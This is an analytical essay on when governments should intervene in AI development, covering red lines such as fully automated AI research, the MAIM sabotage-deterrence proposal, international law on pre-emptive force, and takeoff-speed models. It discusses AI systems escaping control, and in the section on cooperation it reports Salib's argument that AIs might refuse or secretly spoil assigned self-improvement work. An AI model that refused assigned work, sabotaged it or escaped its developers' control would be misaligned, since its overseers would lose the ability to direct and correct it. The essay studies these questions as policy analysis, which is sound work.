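# Thresholds for State Intervention in AI Development: Bright Lines and Gradual Criteria

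## What a threshold for intervention is, and where the idea came from

A threshold for state intervention in artificial intelligence (AI) is a point in the technology's development at which a government would step in. Intervention covers any step by a government to inspect, slow, stop or disable AI development, in its own country or abroad. At home a government can use the law, for example to make companies register every model or training run (the long computation that produces a model) above a certain size, as the scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) proposed in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Abroad it has no such authority, and its options run from diplomacy to sabotage and open force. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out a deterrence regime based on sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction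 (MAIM), in which a state that makes a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared one form of such an attack to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

A government has to decide when it would intervene. It can draw a bright line, which is a threshold fixed in advance. Whether the line has been crossed is meant to be a yes-or-no question, and crossing it is meant to bring a known response. Diplomats and campaigners usually call this a "red line". The government can instead use gradual criteria, where officials weigh several indicators together and respond more strongly as the indicators rise.

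### Rules and standards

Legal theorists call this the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, because the legislature chose the number before anyone drove down the road. "Reasonable care" is a standard, because the driver has to guess what it requires and a court decides after the accident. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis that is still the usual starting point, distinguished the two by whether the law is given its content before or after people act. The distinction doesn't depend on how complicated the law is. A tax code with hundreds of exceptions still consists of rules, and a bright line for AI could also run to several pages of definitions, as long as lawmakers settled them beforehand.

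Rules take more work to write than standards, because someone has to study the problem and commit to an answer. Standards take more work to apply, both for people deciding what they may do and for the judge who reviews it later. Kaplow added that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires, which rules usually make simpler. However, rules can give the wrong result in unusual cases. For example, a speed limit penalizes a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty road but not one who stays just under it in thick fog.

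A rule suits traffic because the work of writing it once saves effort in millions of cases. That advantage is smaller for AI, where the crossing that worries governments might happen only once. But a court that applies a standard such as "reasonable care" after a catastrophe is too late to prevent it. Gradual criteria for AI therefore have to differ from an ordinary legal standard in that officials must apply them while the indicators are still rising.

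States also have a foreign policy reason to fix the line early, because they cannot deter a rival from doing something they have not named. Three conditions in MIRI's checklist for deterrence concern the line itself. The rival must be unable to get the forbidden result without crossing the line, the state deterring it must be able to monitor the line, and governments must be able to communicate it clearly. A line may meet some of these conditions better than others. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easy to state as a number, but it is a proxy threshold, a measurable stand-in for the danger. A large training run may be harmless, and a developer with better algorithms may build something dangerous under the limit.

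### From assistance to full automation

The most commonly suggested bright line is the moment when AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. AI research can be seen as a cycle in which a researcher picks a question, designs an experiment, writes and runs the code, reads the results and decides what to try next.

In the earliest stage of automation, AI only assists a person who directs each step, for example by completing lines of code or summarising papers. Later the person hands over whole sub-tasks, such as building and debugging an experiment, and checks the results. In the last stage AI runs the entire research cycle, including choosing the question and judging whether the answer is good. When many AIs work this way and design the next generation of AI without people, Hendrycks calls it an intelligence recursion. Recursive self-improvement (RSI), an older and looser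 term, means AI improving AI in general, and writers disagree on whether partial automation counts.

By late 2026 the work is well into the middle of this range. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical essay, collected some of the evidence. The AI company Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen about as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. METR attributed about 80% of that acceleration to AI help with coding, with substantial uncertainty.

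The other parts of the cycle have lagged. In a study from the summer that Salvaggio describes, researchers gave AI agents the questions behind papers that human authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, but had not yet published. The agents had to design an experiment, carry it out and evaluate the results without seeing the papers, and the human researchers graded them. The agents could build the technical scaffolding for an experiment but failed at nearly everything else, ignoring feedback and continuing with approaches that had clearly failed. Salvaggio takes this as evidence that skill at tasks with checkable answers, especially coding, does not carry over to research judgement. The finding applies to the models of that summer and may soon be out of date. In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were a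 couple of months away.

A government would need much more precise definitions of these stages before it could use them. The most careful attempt is Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, which came out of a two-day workshop of 20 experts from several countries. It proposes two thresholds. A company crosses the one for automation when AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering", which the paper takes to mean that giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. No company will run that experiment, so somebody has to estimate the answer from signs such as how much code agents write. A company can cross this threshold while still employing hundreds of human researchers, so it is some way short of full automation.

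Clymer and colleagues set their other threshold at the point where AI agents could improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year. By "catastrophic" they meant able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would have to do this with less than 100 times the training compute that leading developers use at the time, and with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues thought AI agents might never cross this threshold, and noted that crossing it need not coincide with the automation of research. That matters for any bright line, because a laboratory could automate nearly all its research and see only modest gains. They also declined to say what response should follow if a threshold was crossed, calling their thresholds "communication tools, not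 triggers for action".

### Takeoff speed, warning time and response time

Whether a trigger is useful depends on how quickly AI advances after reaching it. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to abilities far beyond human ones. In a fast takeoff, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* describes it, a system near human level jumps abruptly to superintelligence. In a slow takeoff, the same change takes years, and governments can see it happening.

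Warning time is the time between the crossing of a threshold and the point after which intervention no longer works. Response time is what a government needs to detect the crossing, decide what to do and carry it out. A threshold is useful only if

warning time > response time.

Suppose a threshold gives six months' warning. A government that needs two months to notice that it has been crossed, three to agree on a response and two to carry it out will finish a month too late, even if the threshold is well drafted. The government can set the threshold earlier, which gives more warning but also catches more harmless work, or it can prepare in advance to respond faster.

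Safety and governance measures fall behind capabilities that change quickly, a problem Clymer and colleagues call "adaptation lag." When they wrote, in April 2025, the American and British government institutes for AI safety assessed models only before public release and had no way to track the systems that companies ran internally. Automated research would take place inside the companies, so detecting it could by itself have used up most of the warning time. Clymer and colleagues also estimate that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. A dangerous improvement might take one year, so most of the work has to be done before the threshold is crossed.

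### Where the idea came from

The argument behind these thresholds dates from the 1960s. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good's definition requires superiority at everything, but the conclusion depends only on the ability to design machines. Today's proposals try to turn that ability into a threshold for intervention. Good did not intend the argument for that purpose and thought that human survival depended on building the machine early.

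The call for states to use force came much later. In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter asked for a six-month pause in AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, replied in TIME magazine that this was far from enough. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he demanded an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would track every specialised AI chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

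Yudkowsky later explained that this meant conventional weapons and not a nuclear first strike, although in the article he did accept some risk of nuclear war for the sake of enforcement. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where long extracts appeared, argued over precedents. One pointed to Israel's airstrikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian nuclear site in 2007, neither of which led to war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, which is weak evidence about a strike on China. The trigger in Yudkowsky's plan was hardware, so nobody would have had to judge how autonomous a research programme had become. Still, as MIRI noted, the plan shares with later ones the assumption that there is some level of progress which outsiders can monitor and interrupt in time to prevent AI smarter than humans.

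Automated research became a topic of diplomacy in March 2024, when IDAIS met in Beijing. The signatories of its statement, who included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, set out five red lines: self-copying and self-improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and deception. The first rules out any system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", including by building a new system of similar or greater ability. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, 27 governments and the European Union agreed to set red lines on AI risk, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit*.

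The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society run the campaign, which launched at the United Nations in September 2025 and has the support of more than 300 prominent figures, including 15 Nobel and Turing laureates. The campaign endorses no particular line, but its examples include a ban on AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization".

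That wording is close to Beijing's, but the Beijing scientists required human assistance as well as approval, so an AI that did all the research by itself would cross their line even if its owners had agreed to it. Under the Global Call's example, a company could authorise the whole process and take no further part in it without crossing the line. Clymer and colleagues remarked that nobody had settled what counts as meaningful human approval.

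With weeks left before the deadline, governments have no such agreement. In September 2026, leaders and ministers of more than 20 countries, together with the European Commission, asked members of the United Nations to consider a new body whose tasks would include convening states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. The United States and China did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global framework on AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That timeline would run well past the Global Call's deadline. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have also urged the US government to back an international effort to build tools for steering the pace of automated AI development,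 but they did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

Lawmakers have also begun to write thresholds into bills, and they need to know whether the full automation of AI research would give governments a clear point at which to act. None of these appeals settled that question. Hendrycks holds that thousands of AIs doing fully automated research would be a visible event that would probably take months and that a rival could disrupt. MIRI replies that it might move too fast for anyone to respond, and that the help AI gives to researchers will grow smoothly, so a developer could advance in steps too small to justify a strike.

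## The case for fully autonomous AI research as the line

The fullest argument for making automated AI research a bright line is still *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They were writing about rival states, though part of the argument applies just as well to a government dealing with companies on its own territory. In outline:

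1. Once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, a developer can hand the research over to them, and progress will speed up sharply.
2. Research at that pace could produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, before anyone else catches up.
3. If the state behind the project keeps control of the result, it can dominate all the others. If it loses control, everyone is in danger.
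4. Other states can see this coming, and they are able to disrupt the project while it is under way.
5. They therefore have reason to disrupt it, and to warn in advance that they will.

Someone could accept nearly all of this argument, including that automated research is dangerous, and still deny that a foreign government may attack the people doing it.

### A decade of research in a year

For Hendrycks and colleagues, an intelligence recursion means "fully autonomous AI research and development". They ask the reader to imagine one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, and then 10,000 copies of it. In raw labour that comes to

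100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 human researchers.

AI copies would increase the workforce of a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers about a thousandfold. Progress would not speed up by nearly as much, since the copies would have to share a limited supply of chips, and some experiments take weeks no matter who designs them. But the argument still holds with a much smaller speedup. Even if research went ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would fit into one year.

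Rivals would care about this because of what it does to a lead. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), put China about six months behind the United States. Suppose the United States starts a recursion with an acceleration factor of 10, meaning that AI progress runs ten times faster than before. China needs six months to reach the point where the Americans began. By then the gap is

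10 × 6 months = 60 months of progress at the old pace.

If China then starts a recursion at the same speed, it is still only six months behind, but those six months now amount to five years of progress. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article makes the same point without the numbers, and says this is why a recursion counts as a "bid for dominance" when other AI development may not.

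### Control kept and control lost

The central argument is that a rival's superintelligence threatens other states whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival keeps control, it can develop new weapons faster than anyone can counter them, and perhaps find a way around other countries' nuclear deterrents. If it loses control, the AI threatens every country, including the one that built it. Other states have reason to act in either case, so they don't need to settle the long dispute about whether people can control superintelligence.

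In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) wrote that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. They also warned that people could lose control of a recursion, because it gives AI systems broad freedom to design their successors while people supervise very little of the work. Even allies would have grounds for alarm, since losing control would endanger them too.

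The dilemma leaves out a third outcome, in which the recursion levels off early and produces nothing extraordinary. Clymer and colleagues allowed for this by separating the automation of research from rapid improvement. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states cannot stake their security on the hope that automated research will produce little when most of the leading companies are planning for it. They quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic on turning a temporary lead into a lasting one, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on doing a decade's research in a year or a month. Such statements are good evidence of what the companies intend but weaker evidence of what will happen, since both men also have an interest in impressing investors.

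Wildeford and Delaney, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubted the claim about dominance. They argued that capabilities might not jump suddenly, and had not done so between 2022 and 2025. China could probably steal an American model by copying its weights, the files that hold what the model has learned. And a country that protected its nuclear forces well enough could still retaliate after an attack, however far behind it was in AI.

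The evidence from 2022 to 2025 predates any recursion, so it cannot rule out a jump in progress during recursion. METR's estimate that Anthropic has recently made about two years' progress in one year is more relevant, but at that rate a six-month lead would amount to only a year's worth of progress. The case for decisive dominance depends on a much larger acceleration than anyone has observed. Theft would close the gap only if the thief also had enough chips to run the stolen model on a similar scale, and China has fewer chips than the United States.

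The nuclear objection seems the hardest to answer. A country whose missiles would survive an attack can fall far behind and still be safe from conquest. But missiles can't protect it from an AI that has escaped everyone's control. If the objection holds, the case for the line rests mainly on the second half of the dilemma, loss of control, and depends heavily on how likely that is.

### Whether AI systems would cooperate

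The argument also assumes that AI systems would be willing to do the work. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives a reason to question this by applying a familiar argument about AI risk to AI itself. People have reason to fear a system more capable than they are if its goals differ from theirs, and nobody knows how to ensure that they match. An AI about to build its successor would be in the same position.

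An AI building a successor could not simply copy its goals into it, because training often produces goals that only resemble what the trainer rewarded. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, cites an AI that learned to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were always scarce. When researchers moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. A successor could pick up unintended goals in the same way and then compete with the original AI or destroy it.

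Salib argued that what happens next depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: recognising this risk, improving AI, and aligning an improved system with its own goals. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, only a few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. If the same order of difficulty holds for machines, an AI would understand the danger before it could solve alignment, and would decline to improve itself until it had. Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time at about human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

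Salib's argument bears on a recursion less than the paper's title suggests. He was writing about AIs that improve themselves on their own initiative, whereas in a recursion a company assigns them the work. He grants that people could push AI past the human level themselves, including by running millions of human-level copies that coordinate freely, which nearly describes a recursion. An AI that refused the work or secretly spoiled it, as Salib thinks some might, would already be partly out of its owners' control. There is little sign of reluctance so far, as Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, which is building its successors.

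### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the dilemma to lead states to sabotage a rival that approaches superintelligence. They recommend that governments prepare for this openly, so that everyone knows which projects would provoke an attack and nobody starts such a project. The means of sabotage range from covert tampering and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, which *Superintelligence Strategy* treats as a last resort. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, unlike an ordinary race, in which each side tries to slow the other.

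The name MAIM imitates Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but under MAIM a state acts before its rival's project succeeds, rather than retaliating after it has been hit. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They therefore consider some standard objections irrelevant. A state can ruin a training run without weapons that survive a first strike, and a ruined run sets the project back whether or not anyone finds out who did it.

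Fully autonomous AI research, or a "recursion", is a better threshold for state intervention than the alternatives. States that waited for superintelligence itself would act too late. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in all areas) as too vague a threshold to shape anybody's expectations. A recursion is a definite activity that requires a great many chips. It is also the point at which dominance and loss of control both become likely.

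The scheme requires AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage, as they are now. The best systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could hold up the supply of advanced chips for months or years. *Against racing to AGI* warns that developers may learn to keep out hackers and saboteurs, which would leave missiles as the only threat and make the standoff dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also gives fear of a rival's advantage and fear of misaligned AI as the two motives for sabotage, and considers such a regime a possible default. The regime would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects well enough and could damage them.

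### From dangerous to justified

Hendrycks and Khoja write that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation of AI by themselves. They rely on the same dilemma, and add that a state pursuing dominance through superintelligence may already be committing an act of war. But "disruption" can mean anything from corrupting the data in a training run to bombing the building, and international law treats those two acts very differently.

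Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. Corn and Jensen's *Attacking Big Data* (Lieber Institute, 2024) lists the three exceptions: the consent of the state concerned, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence. A state running fully autonomous AI research would almost certainly not consent to an attack on it, and the United States, China and Russia can each veto a Council resolution. That leaves self-defence, which Article 51 of the Charter preserves "if an armed attack occurs".

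Read literally, those words mean a state has to wait until someone attacks it. Lawyers who would allow earlier action usually cite the *Caroline*, an American ship that British forces destroyed near Niagara Falls in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, answered that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation", and that its response had stayed within the limits of that need. The Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* traces the whole modern law of self-defence to this exchange.

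Lawyers disagree about what counts as "pre-emptive" force. The law firm ARROWS, in *Predictive Defense Systems and Pre-Emptive Strikes under International Law*, calls force pre-emptive if it meets an imminent attack and preventive if the threat may only materialise later, and notes that preventive war is widely considered aggression. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, calls force against an imminent attack anticipatory, as when an enemy is about to launch missiles. It reserves "pre-emptive" for force against a definite course of action that a state expects to turn into an attack before long. On either usage, the claim to self-defence is weaker the further off the attack is.

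Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor tested the limits of this. The Israeli government said that Iraq meant to make nuclear weapons there and that Israel's chance to act was running out, because an attack after the reactor began operating would have spread radioactive material. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Members could do so and still think an Iraqi bomb would be dangerous, because Iraq was not using the reactor to attack Israel and was not about to.

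A recursion looks more like Osirak than like a missile on its launcher. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that rivals would not stand idly by "if a U.S. monopoly on power was imminent". But Webster's test concerns an imminent attack. Before a monopoly on power leads to an attack, the research has to succeed and a government has to decide to use the result against other countries. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, therefore treat the problem as preventive war, in which states fight to deny a rival an advantage it does not yet have.

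If a developer loses control of an AI, the harm may be more imminent because nobody has to decide to attack. But it is then hard to identify the attacker. An AI's escape from a laboratory is not obviously an armed attack by the country where the laboratory is, and the Charter's drafters had nothing like it in mind.

Some lawyers read imminence more broadly and consider the circumstances of a threat as well as its timing. *Through the Looking Glass, Again* treats imminence as one factor in deciding whether force is necessary. This reading would strengthen the case for acting against a recursion, especially if there would be no later chance to stop it. But it would still be difficult to show that a recursion is an attack, because the analysis begins with somebody who threatens or commits a hostile act. Corn and Jensen concluded that China's AI development was "extremely unlikely" to amount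 to an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were considering AI development in general, so their conclusion may not fully apply to a recursion, but they do not suggest that faster research would qualify as such an attack.

States could also write new law. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, has a draft treaty. Under Article XII, a state with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence in breach of the treaty could sabotage the project or destroy its hardware, if this was necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The drafters invoke Article 51, but the legal case for these attacks would rest mainly on consent, because the parties would agree beforehand not to treat them as aggression.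 The draft also permits attacks on countries that never signed, which that consent would not cover.

The law leaves more room for action short of force. Corn and Jensen think that poisoning a rival's training data would probably not count as force. Many commentators call even Stuxnet a use of force, but no state had done so when Corn and Jensen wrote. Operations short of force are still subject to the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another in matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself. A careful cyber operation that slowed a recursion down might therefore be legal without any argument about imminence, while a missile strike on the same data centre would almost certainly be illegal. Openly threatening the strike would almost certainly be illegal too, since the Charter also bans threats of force, and this is a problem for a deterrence regime.

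Hendrycks and Khoja expect the norms to change as governments grasp what is at stake, and say that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but a prediction that states will come to accept such attacks cannot make the attacks "clearly" warranted now. States already at war, by contrast, do not need a new claim of self-defence for each target. Iranian attacks have damaged three Amazon data centres, and the legal question Just Security took up was whether such buildings are lawful military targets.

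### Self-defence or coercion

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military, objected to MAIM on broader grounds. Their *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) called the threat to sabotage a rival's AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the state pursuing total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, while its rivals are only trying to keep some balance of power.

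The reply works if a recursion is a bid for total dominance, but a company might start one to make money, and a government might start one because it feared that its rival was about to. These motives could look much the same from abroad. The state making the threat decides alone which one it is facing, so it is acting unilaterally even if it turns out to be right. "Coercive" also has a legal meaning here, since coercion is one of the two elements of unlawful intervention. Hendrycks and Khoja would have a stronger argument if they relied on the danger of losing control, which does not depend on what anyone intends.

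The RAND analysts also doubted that the threat would deter anybody. A state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed, so it might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer to this. States can tie the threat to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, and leave rivals free to develop AI in safer ways. A state that is forbidden only to remove people from the research would lose some speed by obeying, but not its whole programme. That makes a narrow line easier to comply with, which is one of the better reasons to draw it at full autonomy.

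Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), repeats these objections and adds another. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Each side would watch the other with something like paranoia, in what the RAND analysts had called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja attribute these dangers to the race for superintelligence and say they would exist with or without a declared policy. That is partly true, but no state has yet tried a declared policy of sabotage, and one could worsen the fear as easily as contain it.

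Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and focus on resilience, for instance by dispersing data centres and protecting critical infrastructure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise argue for a more resilient AI industry that could deter conflict without slowing American progress. If such measures could protect a country from a stronger rival, it would have a choice of means, and using force would fail Webster's test. Resilience probably offers less protection against an AI that nobody controls.

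### A lower bar at home

Most of these obstacles disappear when a government acts on its own territory. The Charter's ban on force covers relations between states. A government that orders a domestic company to halt a recursion needs authority under its own law, which the legislature can supply if it is missing. The government does not have to show that anyone is about to attack. Governments regularly step in because of risk alone. A drug company must satisfy a regulator that a new medicine is safe enough before selling it, and nobody may start up a nuclear power station without a licence.

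Mistaken domestic intervention also does less harm. If officials stop a recursion that would never have produced anything dangerous, the company loses some weeks of work, goes to court if it thinks the order was unlawful, and starts again. If a government makes the same mistake with a missile strike on another country, it may start a war. It is reasonable to require much stronger evidence for the strike than for the order, and a domestic regulator can usually get better evidence because it can send inspectors and demand documents.

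The dilemma changes, because a government has less to fear from its own country's dominance than from a rival's. It might worry about a company becoming more powerful than the state, but that is a different argument from the one about rivals. The danger of losing control is at least as serious as before, because an escaped AI would start out inside the country. Loss of control need not be very likely to justify an inspection or a short pause.

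A government may lack the motive to halt its own companies, since doing so could give the lead to a rival that does not halt its own. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes how the threat of sabotage might change this calculation by leading countries to police their own developers to avoid provoking an attack. If a government ordered its developers to stop for this reason, the foreign threat would have worked without being carried out.

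### Whether states would act on the argument

MAIM is partly a forecast, and states may do what it predicts whether or not they would be justified. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025) divides the forecast into three claims and gives each a probability. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.) The analysis assumes that the United States is in the lead and that China is the country that might attack.

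| Claim | Delaney's probability | Reasons to believe it | Reasons to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI automates research, and China watches American laboratories closely | Nuclear weapons would still deter, and many influential people in China doubt that language models lead to superintelligence |
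| If so, Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% | States take great risks to protect their sovereignty, and American promises of restraint would be hard to trust | China may fear escalation, expect to catch up, or see no clear red line |
| If so, the United States backs down to avoid a world war | about 60% | The American public would rather avoid nuclear war than achieve dominance, and China might agree to slow down too | Hawks may prevail, Washington may think that China is bluffing, or work may go on in protected data centres |

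Multiplying the three gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25,

or about one chance in four that the forecast comes true. The figures also imply something that Delaney does not spell out. The chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. On these numbers a dangerous confrontation is two-thirds as likely as the outcome that the supporters of MAIM hope for.

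These are one analyst's judgements, and multiplying the probabilities ignores how the claims affect each other. China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. If the United States expects an attack, it may decide not to race, or at least not visibly. Deterrence would then have worked, but the second claim counts only delays that attacks cause. The chance that MAIM slows AI development could therefore be somewhat higher than a quarter.

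Delaney separates the forecast from the question of whether MAIM would be good. The answer to that question depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment with and without extra time, and how a future shared with China compares with one the United States dominates. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless without a long pause might accept the risk of some strikes on data centres, but someone who expects escalation to cause a nuclear winter would not accept it.

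The first claim also depends on how fast a recursion moves. If takeoff is very fast, China may not notice in time to intervene. If it is very slow, China can keep up, and the United States never gains a decisive advantage worth attacking over. Delaney argues that China would have both the time and the motive to intervene in an intermediate takeoff, lasting months to years.

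## How takeoff speed moves the line

Delaney's point about speed matters to any government that plans to act at a threshold, even one that only has to deal with its own companies. The government's warning time has to exceed its response time, which depends mostly on how well it has prepared. Warning time depends on how much more AI has to improve after crossing the line before it becomes dangerous, and on how fast it improves.

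Let Y be the distance from the line to the danger, counted in years of progress at the ordinary pace, which is the pace before AI did much of the research. Let g be the acceleration factor after the crossing. If g stays constant,

warning time = Y / g.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the danger begins five years of progress at the ordinary pace beyond the full automation of AI research, and that a government needs four months to respond. Nobody knows the true values.

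| Pace after the crossing (g) | Warning time | Outcome with a four-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 months | eight months to spare |
| 10 | 6 months | two months to spare |
| 15 | 4 months | nothing to spare |
| 100 | about 18 days | about 100 days too late |

If progress runs at ten times the ordinary pace, the government can wait for the recursion itself. At 100 times, it needs a line about 100 days earlier. Progress is slower before the recursion, so those 100 days contain less of it. At twice the ordinary pace they contain about 200 days' worth, or nearly seven months of ordinary progress. In general, the line has to move back by

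h × (response time − Y / g),

where h is the acceleration factor in the last months before the recursion. A value of 2 is close to the present one, going by METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A faster takeoff can move the line back only so far. Even if AI became dangerous the instant a recursion began, the line would move back by only h × response time, which is eight months of ordinary progress in this example. A government therefore needs to recognise the point four months before a recursion starts, without having to know exactly how fast the takeoff will be. Recognising that point requires a good forecast of when a company will finish automating its research, and a faster run-up makes this harder. If h were 5, the same four months would contain 20 months of ordinary progress, and the line would have to cover much weaker systems.

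The example also assumes that g stays constant. Suppose instead that g starts at 10 and doubles every three months. AI would then cover the five years in about 3.8 months rather than six, and the government that had two months to spare would be slightly too late.

### Why progress might speed up or fade

Two papers from the research organisation Forethought can help us think about how g would change after a crossing: Eth and Davidson (2025), *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, and Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress that comes from better algorithms and data alone, without extra chips.

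Researchers tend to find the easy software improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. But once AI does the research, better software also means more or better researchers on the same chips. The returns parameter, r, measures which effect is stronger. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort to date doubles.

In the simplest version of the model, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the AI workforce. When total effort doubles, the workforce therefore grows by a factor of 2ʳ. The next doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the last one, so it lasts

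2 ÷ 2ʳ = 2¹⁻ʳ

times as long. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each takes longer. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes four months:

| r | Length of successive doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4, 4.6, 5.3, 6.1 | progress fades |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | progress stays steady |
| 1.2 | 4, 3.5, 3.0, 2.6 | progress accelerates slowly |
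| 2 | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | progress explodes |

With r at 2, the doublings take only eight months in total, however many there are. Software can't improve without limit, so Davidson and Houlden cap its improvement. With r at 1.2, progress accelerates much more slowly. The pace takes five doublings, or about 15 months, to become twice as fast, though by then the software is 64 times as efficient. A recursion can still be dangerous with r below 1, because handing research over to AI might speed it up several times at the start, and the danger could arrive before the gain wore off.

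Eth and Davidson judged from past progress in fields such as computer vision that r is probably somewhat above 1, but their data were thin and values below 1 are quite possible. Davidson and Houlden used values from about 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2, and assumed that software progress would initially speed up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a central guess of 8. They concluded that a software explosion would probably (about 60%) fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and they put the chance of fitting in more than ten years at about 20%.

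Those results correspond to an average g above 3 and above 10. On these figures, a government that needs four months would usually have enough time if the danger is five years of ordinary progress away. But Davidson and Houlden counted only progress from software, and any growth in the supply of chips would add to it.

The main criticism of the model is that a shortage of chips for experiments could hold the research back. It is hard to tell from the historical data how much this matters, because computing power and the number of researchers grew together. If experiments are the bottleneck, estimates of r based on those data are too high for a recursion in which only the labour grows.

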